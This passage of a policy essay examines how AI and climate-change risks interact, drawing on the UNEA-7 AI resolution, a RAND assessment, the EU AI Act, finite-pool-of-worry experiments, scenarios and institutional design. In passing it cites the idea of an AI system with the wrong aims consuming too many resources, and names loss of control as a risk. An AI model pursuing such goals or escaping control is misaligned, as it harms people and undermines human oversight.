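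Many delegates thought proposed wording on AI's water and energy use was too prescriptive, while others replied that these effects were already well documented. Kenya, which proposed the resolution, also wanted UNEP to study AI systems over their whole life cycle, from mining to disposal. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates opposed this, and the final text leaves it out. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* concludes that the resolution is less ambitious than the EU had hoped but gives UNEP a clear mandate.

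The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Act's definition of existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which would exclude a permanent collapse that left survivors. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths.

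In their assessment for the research organisation RAND, Willis and colleagues examined AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions separately, then described how these dangers might interact. They say AI could worsen climate change if a system with the wrong aims used too many resources, or ease it by producing new technology. They also suggest that a less stable society might be more likely to misuse AI. They describe these links only in words and don't estimate the combined risk.

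Assessing AI and climate risks separately can understate the chance of extreme warming. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at under 1% and call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. In DICE-AI, however, transformative AI combined with weak climate policy leads to 4.2°C of warming by 2100. If that combination has even a 2% chance, and the model's projection is accurate, the estimate of under 1% is too low.

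The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names environmental protection among its aims, but its environmental requirements are modest. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models' known or estimated energy use. The Act also encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability. Developers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Warming could cause all of these harms, but the definition covers only risks specific to a model's advanced capabilities, so emissions from its electricity supply would probably not count.

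Over 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the leading international review of AI risks. The 2025 edition covered environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues intend it to complement broader assessments, including one by a UN scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is sensible if another body examines how AI and climate risks interact, but an assessment of AI's electricity use would not do that.

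Projects that do study how risks interact often leave out climate change. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project on how AI changes existing dangers. It covered nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and military AI. None of these official assessments or projects estimates how much AI and climate change together raise or lower total risk, although the work by Willis and colleagues comes closest.

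### Whether one worry crowds out another

Assessing the two risks together might seem unwise if people can worry about only so much, an idea psychologists call the finite pool of worry. If the idea is right, a campaign about AI could weaken support for climate policy, and the two risks would compete for public concern even if AI had no physical effect on the climate.

The closest experimental evidence compares AI's dangers with each other rather than with climate change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing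 various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risks raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, participants who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

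These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget AI's present harms. They are weaker evidence about climate change, because the published article gives no results for climate concern and five headlines are very different from years of news coverage. People might also find it easier to worry about two effects of AI than about AI and an unrelated danger.

Research on other crises has produced mixed results. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because the same people answered both surveys, a change in who took part cannot explain the result. But the study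 had no comparison group without a pandemic, so climate concern might otherwise have risen further.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies that reached different conclusions about whether other crises distract people from climate change. In one set of experiments, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. The climate-only text may account for part of this difference by raising support. In another experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. Recessions in Britain and the United States, however, seem to have reduced concern about the climate.

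Błaszczyk and Dyczek also analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Just over half said that the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years. The war had not exhausted people's capacity to worry about the climate, though the survey does not show whether they had worried more before the invasion.

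An AI emergency may leave ministers no time for climate change, even if they still care about it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a study of several countries in which people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not necessarily worry about it less. A survey of the public would not detect this effect on ministers.

There is even less evidence on whether concern about AI diverts money from climate work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether talk of existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A foundation with a fixed budget that starts funding AI safety must spend less on something else, but it could cut medical research rather than climate work. Researchers could test this by comparing climate grants from foundations that began funding AI safety with those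 from similar foundations that did not.

Such a comparison would have to rule out other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and so distracts from present harms, noting that the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Likewise, a recession might lead a foundation to cut its climate grants in the same year it made its first AI grant. For now, there is no good reason to avoid discussing one risk for fear of weakening concern about the other, but governments should still protect the staff and budgets for each.

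### Four scenarios for 2045

When researchers cannot estimate probabilities, they sometimes write scenarios instead. The academic article *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* develops four scenarios for 2045. According to the abstract reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, they explore how systems of government shape AI development and climate policy, and how AI and climate change shape those systems. The scenarios are meant to widen people's sense of what could plausibly happen, not to predict the future.

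Scenarios suit this problem well because they include political choices, such as two governments abandoning a climate agreement because they distrust each other over AI. DICE-AI cannot represent that sequence because it has a single planner. Describing it in a scenario can help officials notice where they could interrupt it.

Scenarios can also expose weaknesses in a policy. Willis and colleagues recommend testing sets of policies against many possible futures and choosing those that work reasonably well in most of them. Suppose a planner imagines four worlds that combine fast or slow AI progress with good or bad relations between countries. A slowdown by one country might help in a cooperative world but fail if a hostile rival kept going, while food reserves could save lives in all four. The planner would learn that a slowdown depends on an agreement rivals can check, without knowing how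 likely each world is.

Four scenarios cannot show how likely anything is. Their writers chose which futures to include, so if three end badly, that does not mean the chance of a bad outcome is 75%. An AI race caused by a food crisis that was itself caused by a drought is less likely than an AI race from any cause, but the added detail can make it seem more believable. Scenarios are also poor evidence that one event would cause another, since the writers decide what happens next.

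### Separate or joint institutions

One argument for separate institutions is that the two risks require different expertise. An inspector who tests whether an AI system can design a pathogen needs different skills, and different access to secrets, from an official who measures methane leaks. AI rules may also need to change within months, while investors in power plants want climate rules that last for decades. If one body were responsible for both risks, a single political defeat or budget cut could weaken protection against both.

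Combining negotiations can also spread disagreements from one to the other. The UN resolution on AI nearly failed over whether rich countries should pay for poorer ones to develop AI for environmental purposes, an argument familiar from climate talks. The United States rejected the outcomes of the same meeting and denounced what it called "climate change theatre". If an AI safety treaty also required climate commitments, the United States might stay out, and its participation matters most because American companies build many of the most advanced AI systems.

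The case for joint institutions is that specialists can overlook the harm their policies do elsewhere. Graham and Wiener blamed many bad trade-offs on agencies with narrow responsibilities and on decisions made without the people who would bear the side effects. An energy ministry might approve AI control of every power grid to save fuel, without considering what would happen if the same fault disabled them all. An AI regulator might delay a specialised model that would make the grids safer. The Global Challenges Foundation argues that governments cannot deal with climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately.

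Governments can coordinate work on AI and climate risks without creating a joint regulator. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose analysing different catastrophic risks together. Willis and colleagues favour polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies each have part of the authority. A climate ministry and an AI regulator could keep their separate powers but share a small team to review policies that affect both risks. They could also jointly fund food reserves and backup power, which each might underfund if acting alone.

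This arrangement fits the evidence better than a merger, because most climate policies hardly affect the danger from AI, and most AI safety rules hardly affect the climate. The team could concentrate on the exceptions, such as AI control of power grids, solar geoengineering and very rapid economic growth. It would need the right to see confidential plans and to publish its objections, or the ministries could ignore it. UNEP could try joint assessment early, in its report on AI. When the UN Environment Assembly next meets, in December 2027, UNEP could show delegates how AI-driven growth would affect emissions, as well as how much electricity data centres use.
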